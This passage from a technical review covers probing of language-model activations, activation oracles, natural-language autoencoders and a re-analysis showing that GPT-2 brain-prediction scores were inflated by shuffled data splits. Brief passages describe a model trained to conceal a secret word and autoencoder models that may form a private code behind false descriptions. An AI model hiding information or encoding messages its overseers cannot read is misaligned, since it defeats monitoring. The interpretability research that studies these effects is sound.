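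$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \, \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{batch } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the size of the first batch and $B$ is the number of batches. The probability $q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)$ is the one that a probe trained on all the batches before batch $j$ gives to the correct label $y_m$ when it sees the activations $h_m$. A rule that the probe can pick up from a few examples makes all later batches cheap. Arbitrary labels stay expensive for longer, because earlier labels don't help to predict the label of a word that hasn't come up yet.

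Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using the unselective probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embedding, which ignores context. Without compression, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, arbitrary tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, arbitrary tags (kilobits) |
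|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones. This is expected, since an arbitrary tag depends only on the word, while the right tag for "love" depends on context that layer 0 lacks. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 0 encodes arbitrary tags better than parts of speech. But the code for the arbitrary tags is about 75% longer. Accuracy at layer 0 gave the misleading ranking in eight of ten probe designs, and code length gave it in none.

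A second version of the method penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes hidden units that don't help enough to offset the penalty. On layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the arbitrary tags kept 272 and 260. Tags that can be learned from fewer examples thus also appear to need a smaller probe.

This is a good answer to the information-theoretic argument, because two layers with identical information can have very different code lengths. But the result is relative, because the code length depends on the dataset and the kind of probe Alice and Bob agree to train, and there is no length below which a layer counts as representing a concept. Layer 0 already compresses the real tags about thirtyfold, so much of what makes them easy to predict is present before the network uses any context.

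Researchers can also plot accuracy against the complexity of the probe, and keep each probe whose accuracy no simpler probe matches. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues called this approach "Pareto probing" in 2020. Hewitt and Liang's results show why a curve is more informative than one score. For parts of speech, the curve is almost flat, with 97.2% accuracy at 10 hidden units and 97.3% at 1,000. For finding each word's grammatical parent, the best simple probe they selected reached 91.0%, against 92.8% for a probe with two hidden layers selected the same way. Some information about sentence structure therefore seems to need a nonlinear readout. This is uncertain, though, because the more accurate probe also did better on the control task, at 89.8% against 83.1%.

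### Selectivity depends on the activations too

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, so that accuracy on them measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights reset to random values. Accuracy would have stayed about the same if the assumption were right, but it fell from 69.6% to 45.7% with a multilayer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% with a linear probe.

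They also tried a readout without a separate probe. They trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the text and took the label from GPT-2's own next-word prediction. On the trained network, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8, which would suggest that it learns the most by itself. But it did best of the three on the random network, where a low score is the desired result. It tagged only 13.1% of the words correctly, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe tagged 47.9% correctly and the linear probe 38.8%.

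A likely reason is that training a network changes how easily a probe can identify individual words, and accuracy on the control task depends on identifying them. Hewitt and Liang use the same effect to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. Selectivity therefore works best for choosing between probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between two layers or two networks may come from how they encode word identity and have little to do with the concept.

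### What linearity does and does not guarantee

Linear probes had the highest selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments, but they still scored 71.2% on arbitrary labels, which requires a lot of memorising. A good held-out score shows that weighted sums of activations can recover the labels of the stimuli tested, but those sums may track something that accompanies the concept, such as word identity.

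We can conclude even less when a linear probe fails. In the toy network, no line could separate dog and saw from cat and hammer, but multiplying the two units gives that label exactly. The Othello network is a real example. A stone is black if it is black's turn and the stone belongs to the player about to move, or if it is white's turn and the stone belongs to the opponent. If the network encodes ownership and turn along separate directions, colour depends on their product, so linear probes for colour will do badly even though the network tracks the board almost perfectly.

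*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) describes a way to check, without training a probe, whether a linear classifier can separate the labels in a set of activations. The method groups activation vectors that have the same label, merging two groups only if the region they span together doesn't overlap with a group that has another label. If the process ends with one group per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. For 17 part-of-speech tags, four of five sets of activations ended with exactly 17 groups, while the fifth, from the language model RoBERTa-large, ended with 1,487.

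That number makes the nonlinearity look larger than it is, since a linear classifier still got 99.97% of the training words right. A few badly placed points can block many merges. The study's finding about ordinary probes may matter more in practice. On a task about the meanings of prepositions, the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to about 8% between training runs. Small differences between layers or networks can easily come from this variation.

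### Language models that describe activations

Since 2024, researchers have built readouts far more expressive than any multilayer probe. They insert the activations of one language model, the target, into a second language model and ask it questions in ordinary English, such as "What is the model thinking about?" The second model is often a copy of the target. Because it has billions of weights and a great deal of its own knowledge, there is more reason to worry that its answers don't come from concepts found in the activations. It might reconstruct the target's input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and answer from that text, or it might answer from what it learned in its own training.

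Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (earlier titled *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*). They use "privileged information" to mean information available from the target model's internal state but not from its input or from prompting it.

The first test used a benchmark from earlier work, which asks for facts such as a country's currency. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to answer questions about activations, got 64% right on average. The same model also got 64% when given the input text instead of the activations. A separate model was then trained to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering the questions from this reconstruction matched or beat the Llama model's answers from activations on four of the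 six categories and fell short on the two about athletes. High scores on this benchmark therefore can't show that a model's description of activations reveals anything beyond the input text.

The most telling test uses invented people. Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies that gave each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, then supplied the describing model with activations from prompts about those people. The describing model had not been trained on the biographies. It named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the ethnic associations of the names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. With wholly invented attributes, the score was 0% throughout. The researchers then reversed the set-up so that only the describing model had learned the invented facts. Given the target's activations,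 it named the right food 45% of the time, although the target had never encountered any of the answers. Guessing from a short list may explain part of that score, but the list must have come from the describing model.

The reversed test is strong evidence that a describing model can report its own knowledge as the target's. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in an accessible form. In a related version with enough data to train a linear probe, the probe scored only 18% to 38%.

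Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied by training describing models on a more varied set of about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activations. They then applied these "oracles" to altered copies of the target that the oracles had never seen. On their own version of the shuffled-biography test, accuracy for open models was about 14%, compared with 5% without the training, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. In another test, they trained the target to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals.

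Text inversion can't easily explain these successes, since the answers weren't in the text. The oracle's own knowledge can't easily explain them either, since the secrets existed only in the altered copies. So some descriptions draw on the target's activations. But at 14% or 21% accuracy, most of the oracle's answers are wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that they rarely indicate which are guesses.

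Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to eliminate text inversion through training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle the activations from the first part, and asked about the second, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. On the secret-word task, sampling ten answers and keeping only the cases where at least eight agreed raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but discarded about four fifths of the cases. Oracles trained further on specific classification tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. The extra expressiveness of oracles therefore seems to add little when a researcher can define and label a concept in advance. Oracles are more useful for open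 questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

A method from Anthropic also checks the description itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, which they couldn't do if the descriptions were unrelated to the activations.

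However, a description can allow good reconstruction without being true. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Both models in the method normally start by training on an outside model's guesses about what the target model is representing. The experimenters replaced these guesses with deliberately false statements. After full training, the reconstruction score was 0.68, against 0.70 with normal guesses, yet a language model judge rated 99.3% of the claims implausible. Even with the normal start, it rated only 7.6% plausible. This is probably partly because the descriptions, true or false, nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed for reconstruction. The two models may also develop a private code in which a false sentence reliably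 stands for some feature of the input.

The experiment used a small model and little data, and Anthropic's larger system does better. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the false details and use other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

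## Predicting brain responses from GPT-2, and the re-analysis

A probe can get new sentences right because their words appeared in its training data. Encoding models have a similar shortcut. A test response may come from within a few seconds of a training response, and the two tend to be alike because brain activity changes slowly. This shortcut inflated the scores in the most cited study of how well language models predict brain responses.

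### The 2021 study

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared how well 43 language models predict human brain activity. The simplest were static word vectors such as GloVe, which, like fastText, ignore context. A few were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary. Most were transformers, which compute each word's activations using many other words at once. Unidirectional transformers such as GPT-2 use only earlier words, while bidirectional ones such as BERT also use later words.

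The recordings came from three older experiments.

| Dataset | Participants | Material | Recording | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time | fMRI | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Sentences | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read one word at a time | ECoG | 0.17 | close to 100% |
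| Stories | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes, heard | fMRI | 0.20 | 32% |

In all three, the analysis covered only the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords. For each layer of each model, Schrimpf and colleagues used ordinary least squares to fit a linear map on 80% of the stimuli, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different test stimuli. They estimated the noise ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from those of the others, and reported the normalized score of each model's best layer.

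GPT2-XL did best overall. The result became known as 100% of the explainable variance, but the scores are ratios of correlations and have to be squared to give shares of variance. A perfect score on the passages corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.32, which explains about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. The score on the stories was 32%, which when squared is about a tenth of the variance that a perfect model could explain there.

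Across the 43 models, those that better predicted the next word of a text tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on a standard set of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Models with higher brain scores also tended to predict people's reading times better (r = 0.65).

Even untrained, with random weights, GPT2-XL reached about 51% of the ceiling on average across the three datasets. To check whether the number of features could explain this, Schrimpf and colleagues gave each word a random vector the same length as GPT2-XL's. These vectors scored below 15% on average.

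They concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". They took the untrained models' scores as a sign that the transformer architecture itself contributes to the match, and speculated that human cortex may also start with enough structure to learn language quickly. Later studies built on the same data and methods. For example, Hosseini and colleagues reported in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) that a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years, already predicted the fMRI responses almost as well as possible.

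### One passage, two ways of splitting it

In April 2026, Hadidi and colleagues published a re-analysis of the same three datasets in *Nature Communications*. Idan Blank co-wrote both studies. Their main objection is about which stimuli go into the test set.

For example, a passage might have four sentences about beekeeping. Each sentence stays on the screen for four seconds and is followed by a four-second pause, so the sentences start eight seconds apart. A shuffled split assigns sentences to training or testing at random, so sentences 1, 3 and 4 may end up in the training set and sentence 2 in the test set. When a random fifth of the 384 sentences from the larger passage experiment is held out, more than 99% of the test sentences have at least one sentence from their own passage in the training set. A contiguous split puts all four sentences in the same set, either training or test.

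Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, a property called temporal autocorrelation. Some of the resemblance comes from the text, since all four sentences are about beekeeping, but some is unrelated to it. For example, if a participant's attention lapses for half a minute, the responses to all four sentences may shift together. GPT2-XL's activations for the four sentences also resemble each other, partly because the model receives the earlier sentences of the passage as context. Under a shuffled split, a linear map can therefore learn which activations belong to the beekeeping passage and how the voxel was responding at the time, and use this to predict the response to sentence 2.

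### A baseline that knows only what is close in time

Hadidi and colleagues tested how far this shortcut goes by building a model with no information about language. Its name is the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model, or OASM. It starts with one unit per sentence, active for that sentence and zero for all others. A bell-shaped filter then blurs the activations within each passage, so neighbouring sentences share some activity, while sentences from different passages share none. With two passages and a rounded-off filter, the activations could look like this:

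| Sentence | Four units for passage A | Four units for passage B |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A2 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A3 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A4 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 |

Suppose a voxel's average response over the whole experiment is 5, but its responses to A1, A3 and A4 are 7, 8 and 7. If we fix the constant at 5 and set the ridge penalty to 1, the map predicts 6.9 for the held-out A2 from its neighbours alone. If the whole of passage A is in the test set instead, its four units are zero for every training sentence, so the regression gives them zero weight and predicts 5 for all four sentences. OASM must therefore score zero under contiguous splits.

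Under shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets, and GPT2-XL was never significantly better, with or without a penalty in the regression. This was also true for three ways of combining GPT2-XL's activations for several tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector: using only the last token's activations, averaging them or adding them up. GPT2-XL has 48 layers to choose from, so the researchers tried 48 widths for OASM's filter to keep the comparison fair.

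With contiguous splits, OASM's score fell to zero, as expected. GPT2-XL's scores also dropped but stayed significantly above zero. So GPT2-XL's activations contain information that predicts responses to new passages, but the scores from shuffled splits greatly overstate how well they predict them.

The comparison also undercuts the argument about children's language exposure. OASM uses no text, yet it matches a fully trained GPT2-XL under shuffled splits, so a high score from such a split can't show that a model has learned language from a realistic amount of text.

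### Measuring the overlap between two models

Two models can have equal scores and predict different parts of the brain response. Variance partitioning measures how much of what they predict is the same. Researchers fit one regression on the baseline $M$, one on the language model $G$, and one on both sets of features together. The share of the language model's explained variance that the baseline also explains is

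$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{M+G} - R^2_{M}}{R^2_{G}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

The numerator is what the language model adds once the baseline is already in the regression.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint from the same group, gives figures that we can put into the formula. In one comparison, the baseline contains only each sentence's length and position in the passage. On the 384-sentence experiment with contiguous splits, $R^2$ was 0.0147 for the baseline, 0.0315 for GPT2-XL, and 0.0340 for the two together. GPT2-XL thus adds 0.0340 − 0.0147 = 0.0193, which is 61% of its own 0.0315. The baseline accounts for the other 39%.

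With a single ridge penalty, the combined regression tends to give too little weight to a baseline of five features when it is fitted alongside 1,600 activations. The researchers therefore used banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty. Even so, noise can make the combined model score worse than GPT2-XL alone. When that happened, they used GPT2-XL's score instead, because the baseline would otherwise get credit for variance it doesn't explain.

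By this measure, under shuffled splits, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained for the passages, over 50% for the sentences and nearly 100% for the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to OASM significantly improved predictions in about 20% of voxels for the passages, about 30% of electrodes for the sentences and none of the brain regions for the stories. The overlap may be smaller for the sentences because they were recorded with ECoG, whose signals are probably less autocorrelated than fMRI signals.

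The formula doesn't show why the two models overlap. Sentences from the same passage are close in time and similar in meaning, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variance OASM predicts is probably linguistic. But under shuffled splits, we can't separate the effects of timing and meaning in these data. A score is poor evidence that GPT2-XL processes language as people do if a model that doesn't process language can match it.

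### Which findings survived contiguous splits

Hadidi and colleagues found that shuffling raises some scores more than others, so it can distort comparisons between layers and models. In the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL did best under shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best under contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.60, −0.86 or −0.85, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. The order also tended to reverse in the stories with two of the three methods. In the sentences it stayed roughly the same, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61.

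Schrimpf and colleagues reported that middle-to-late layers best predicted brain responses to the passages. But according to Feghhi and colleagues, the scores that Schrimpf's team released with their code show the opposite pattern, with middle layers doing worst. Feghhi and colleagues don't know why the published figure differs.

The re-analysis then compared 44 models, including most of the original ones plus newer transformers and recurrent networks. With contiguous splits and the best way of combining tokens for each model, unidirectional transformers like GPT-2 had no consistent advantage over bidirectional transformers or recurrent networks. Static word vectors did worse than models that use context, as in the original study.

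Part of GPT-2's earlier advantage came from using only the last token of each sentence, which in the passages is always a full stop. With this method, unidirectional transformers significantly outperformed bidirectional ones in 51% of pairwise comparisons on the passages, even with contiguous splits. Averaging or adding the activations across tokens reduced this to below 10%. This is probably because only the last token in GPT-2 can draw on the whole sentence, whereas every token in a bidirectional model can, so the full stop has no special role in summarizing it.

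The link between next-word prediction and brain prediction mattered most for the original conclusion. Hadidi and colleagues tested it on the 36 models used in both studies, with the original study's next-word scores. With contiguous splits and the best method for each model, the correlation was significant in all three datasets when the two sets of static word vectors were included, but in none of them among the 34 models that use context. Static vectors predict both the next word and brain responses poorly, so those two data points were enough to produce the trend. With shuffled splits, the correlation among the 34 models was significant in 6 of 12 analyses.

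The re-analysis also gave little support to the claim that a model that predicts one dataset well will predict the others well. Without the static vectors, the models' scores correlated between datasets in only one of nine tests that used the same token method for every model.

Failing to find a correlation in small, noisy datasets is weak evidence that none exists. The models that use context also differ less from one another than from static vectors, so a real trend among them would be harder to detect. The re-analysis therefore removes the support these three datasets seemed to give the predictive-processing theory, but it doesn't refute the theory.

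### What is left for the trained model to explain

GPT2-XL's remaining score under contiguous splits could still come from simple properties of the text. For the passages, Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from each sentence's position in its passage and its number of words (word rate), using five numbers per sentence in total. For the eight-word sentences, they used each word's position, including a signal that rises steadily from the first word to the last. For the stories, they used signals that rise at the beginning and then level off, and the number of words in each two-second stretch.

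This baseline predicted the passages about as well as static word vectors did. It did about as well on the sentences as the models that use context, and better than them on the stories. For the passages, the researchers added GloVe's word vectors to the baseline, and the combination accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% in the sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. GPT2-XL significantly improved on these baselines in only 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the story regions. Three other language models gave similar results.

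For the passages, Feghhi and colleagues had earlier added features step by step, starting with the simplest. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that each baseline accounted for in each of the dataset's two experiments, averaged over participants.

| Baseline | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
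| + vectors for word senses | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Word-sense vectors differ for a computer mouse and the animal, so choosing the right one requires context. To get the structure features, the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each sentence with others that played the same grammatical role, then averaged GPT2-XL's activations over 100 such sentences. The averages mostly reflected grammar. Together, word sense and structure added less than ten percentage points in either experiment, so most of GPT2-XL's success on these passages doesn't require understanding words in context.

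Context still appears to contribute something. In the 2026 analysis, GPT2-XL predicted responses to the passages significantly better than position, word rate and GloVe combined, with two of the three ways of combining tokens. Crediting variance to the simpler model whenever it overlaps with a richer one is also a problem. Position and word rate explained about 55% of the variance that GloVe explained, and over 80% of the variance that the structure features explained. Longer sentences contain more words and more complicated grammar, so these properties rise and fall together. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the passages are a poor dataset for finding out which features of language drive the predictions, and this applies to meaning and grammar as much as to their own baseline.

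### How random weights encode length and position

Under contiguous splits, position and word rate accounted for even more of the variance explained by the untrained network, over 98% in each of the three datasets. They predicted the responses in every dataset at least about as well as untrained GPT2-XL did, and the network didn't significantly improve on them in any voxel, electrode or region.

It may seem odd that random weights carry this information at all. Feghhi and colleagues trace it to two ordinary parts of GPT-2.

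The summed activations encode sentence length because of GELU, a nonlinear function that GPT-2 applies to the units inside each layer. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. If its inputs are spread evenly around zero, its outputs have a positive average (about 0.28 for a standard normal distribution). The random weights that follow turn this average into a vector that is roughly the same for every token. When researchers add up the activations for all the tokens in a sentence, they also add up this shared vector, so a sentence of 16 tokens contains about twice as much of it as a sentence of 8. A linear map can recover sentence length by measuring how far the sum extends in the direction of that vector.

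GPT-2's activations reflect a sentence's position in its passage because of how the model represents word order. The model has a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the vector of the word there. Before training, these position vectors are random but the same for every passage. The first sentence of any passage uses roughly the first dozen position vectors, and the second uses the next dozen. Sentences in the same place in their passages therefore have similar activations, even when they share no words. In the 384-sentence experiment, the best layer in 6 of 10 random networks was the input layer, where the model has only added the word and position vectors together.

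The explanation for length depends on adding up tokens, while Schrimpf and colleagues used only the last one. But the last token also has a position vector, which encodes how far into the passage the sentence ends. Their control used random word vectors that were as long as GPT2-XL's but contained no information about position, so it ruled out the number of features as an explanation, but not position.

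A linear map can predict brain responses from a transformer's activations even if nothing in the transformer's architecture is brain-like. A transformer needs some way to represent word order, and experimenters often present text in a regular format. When brain responses also change with a sentence's position, the map can predict them from the position information in the activations.

### How far the criticism reaches

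Position sometimes tracks a real linguistic process. In the original experiment with eight-word sentences, activity at many electrodes rose from word to word, and the researchers linked this rise to the construction of the sentence's meaning. A baseline that encodes position would therefore predict this activity well. Position and content may also be linked in the passages, because some of them organise their information in a consistent order. In the stories, by contrast, the positional signals appear at the beginning, where other researchers have also found a ramp in fMRI data that is probably an artefact. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they can't separate position from linguistic content in the passages and sentences.

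The re-analysis may also underestimate GPT2-XL. Fitting 1,600 weights to a few hundred noisy samples is harder than fitting five, and separate penalties only partly offset this disadvantage. With more data per participant, GPT2-XL might add more to the simple baselines. For the stories, the overlap figure of "nearly 100%" is also unstable and means little, because GPT2-XL explains almost no variance there under contiguous splits and the formula divides by that amount.

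Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who also builds encoding models, raised similar points in his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), which reviews a preprint of the re-analysis with a more sweeping title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Nastase agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 study, but worried that readers would apply the criticism to all brain prediction with language models. He spot-checked work from several other groups and found that it used contiguous splits or separate test stories, though he admitted that he had chosen work he already knew.

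The review also describes the three datasets as unusual. They have ten, five and five participants, and much of the material consists of short texts written for experiments. The choice of voxels may also favour simple baselines. The test that locates the language network selects voxels that respond strongly to any sentence, whereas an encoding model needs voxels whose responses differ from one sentence to the next. Responses may vary more in this way in voxels outside the network.

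The published article has a narrower scope. It surveys 28 studies that used other neural datasets and finds that only one study shuffled its splits. Eight studies in total shuffled their splits, mostly on the three datasets in question, and only one of the eight clearly stated this. The article also corrects a small leak that Nastase had spotted in the preprint's own method by rescaling the features using only the training data, rather than the training and test data together.

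*LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for building encoding models, reports that shuffled splits also gave substantially higher scores on two other fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Scores fell with contiguous splits, and fell further when samples at the boundary between training and test blocks were removed. Some newer studies take more precautions. For example, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) adds control features that are random but have the same autocorrelation. Studies with longer recordings and more natural stories have often found the correlation with next-word prediction that disappeared here.

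### The response from the original group

Schrimpf's group does not appear to have published a formal reply to the re-analysis. The notes to its public code, *neural nlp*, describe a separate mistake. When the researchers ran the models on the passages, the context accidentally included sentences from other passages on the same topic. They report that correcting this hardly changes the scores, but the correction doesn't address the effect of the splits.

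The closest thing to a reply is *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original paper. It cites the 2024 preprint and uses a stricter test. For the passages, it holds out whole topics, so a passage about beekeeping is never used to predict responses to another on the same subject. This halved the raw scores of trained models, which supports the criticism of shuffled splits. The study also followed eight models through training and found that the relationship between next-word prediction and brain scores faded once the models became better than people at predicting words, which is a more limited claim than the one from 2021.

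Researchers still disagree about untrained networks. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, the scores of untrained networks fell even more than those of trained models, but still reached about half the trained level. The group attributes the remaining score to the way the architecture combines information from several words. But holding out topics doesn't rule out sentence position or length as explanations, because every topic has passages with a first, second and third sentence, and sentences that vary in length.

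## Why untrained networks predict brains and labels

Linear maps can often predict part-of-speech tags or brain responses from the activations of an untrained network. In untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position account for nearly all of this predictive success on the brain data described so far. Similar predictions work with untrained image networks and with the untrained recurrent networks in early probing studies. Prediction can work without training because the architecture preserves structure already in the input, and random nonlinear units can turn nonlinear relations into linear ones.

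### How a random unit can make a target linear

The exclusive-or of two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum plus a constant can produce it, because any such sum $f$ satisfies

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1).$$

Both sides contain each weight once and the constant twice. For exclusive-or, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. The toy network had the same problem when no line could separate dog and saw from cat and hammer.

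Adding one rectified unit, $h = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, solves the problem. A rectified unit outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the exclusive-or, and it is a weighted sum of the two bits and the new unit.

The weights of $h$ suit this problem, but random weights often work too. A random unit computes $\max(0,\, a x_1 + b x_2 + c)$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. If its output is positive for some of the four inputs and zero for others, it breaks the equality above, and exclusive-or becomes an exact weighted sum of $x_1$, $x_2$ and the unit. About 45% of random units meet this condition, so a layer of ten has a 99.7% chance of containing at least one. Such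 a layer is not specific to exclusive-or, since it makes all 16 labellings of the four inputs linearly readable.

The rectification is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Without a nonlinear step, no number of random layers would help.

The width of a random layer limits what a linear map can read from it. Twenty bits have about a million possible patterns, so a layer would need about a million units before a linear map could read every labelling of those patterns. At realistic widths, a linear map can read only some targets, and which ones depends largely on the architecture.

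### What untrained language models keep from the text

A transformer begins by giving each token its own vector, which is random before training. If a text uses 1,000 different words and the vectors have 1,600 entries, the words' vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. A probe can therefore score well on an untrained network by learning a label for each word, as in the control tasks.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, found an early example. They compared trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, with an untrained one on part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,327 tags describing its role in the sentence's structure. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, making them more expressive than linear maps. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network was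 only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags.

With 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network fell below every trained network on both tasks, and even below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from the random activations and memorising which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from the activations at a given position. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The untrained network's activations therefore retain enough information about the local text for a probe to predict tags, given enough training examples. Reservoir computing, an older technique that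 trains only a readout on top of a fixed random network, relies on the same property.

In *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models*, Ware (2024) asked whether such word properties could explain why untrained GPT-2 models predict fMRI responses. Ware fitted linear maps from every layer to features of 7,958 words. Untrained models predicted the current word's part of speech and frequency reasonably well, but not as well as trained models.

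However, predictions of word features got worse in deeper layers, while predictions of brain responses stayed level or improved slightly. Untrained GPT2-XL also predicted brain responses better than the smallest GPT-2 did, but predicted every word feature worse. Word features therefore can't fully explain the brain scores. Ware used Schrimpf's code and the passages dataset, so the shuffled splits may also have contributed to those scores.

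Ware also looked for single units that respond selectively to one part of speech. At the input layer, 20% of the units in the untrained models were selective for determiners such as "the" and "a", compared with 9% in the trained model. Almost none were selective for nouns or adjectives. "The" makes up 54% of the determiners in the text, so these units may simply respond to that word. Prepositions, 34% of which are "of" or "in", were the only other category with many selective units.

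### Random convolutional networks and visual cortex

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, then usually pools the results from neighbouring positions. Even with random weights, each filter output combines pixels from one small patch, so it depends on local contrast and texture. Neurons in early visual cortex also respond to small parts of the visual field.

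Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) tested how well untrained networks predict brain responses. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks, and enlarged the last layer of each by orders of magnitude. They then fitted linear maps from the networks' activations to recordings from V4 and IT in monkeys and to human fMRI responses. They compared these networks with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on a large set of labelled photographs.

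Widening helped all three architectures, but convolutional networks by far the most. Some of them rivalled the trained AlexNet at predicting monkey IT. In humans, the best came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its score in higher regions. Removing the rectification lowered the scores sharply and eliminated the benefit of width, as the exclusive-or example would suggest. Scrambling the pixels, so that each filter combined scattered points instead of a patch, also lowered the scores and reduced the benefit of width.

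A much smaller number of principal components predicted the responses almost as well as the full layer, so the number of features doesn't explain the result. A linear classifier trained to recognise scenes from the best network's features did far worse than the same kind of classifier trained on AlexNet's. A network can therefore predict visual cortex well without making scene categories easy to read out.

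Other work also finds that random networks do best in early visual areas. Farahat's doctoral thesis (2025) reports that sufficiently complex random convolutional networks predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained network matched human V1 better than the same architecture did after standard training, even though the untrained network classified only 10% of test images correctly and the trained one 75%. The study couldn't distinguish the networks in IT.

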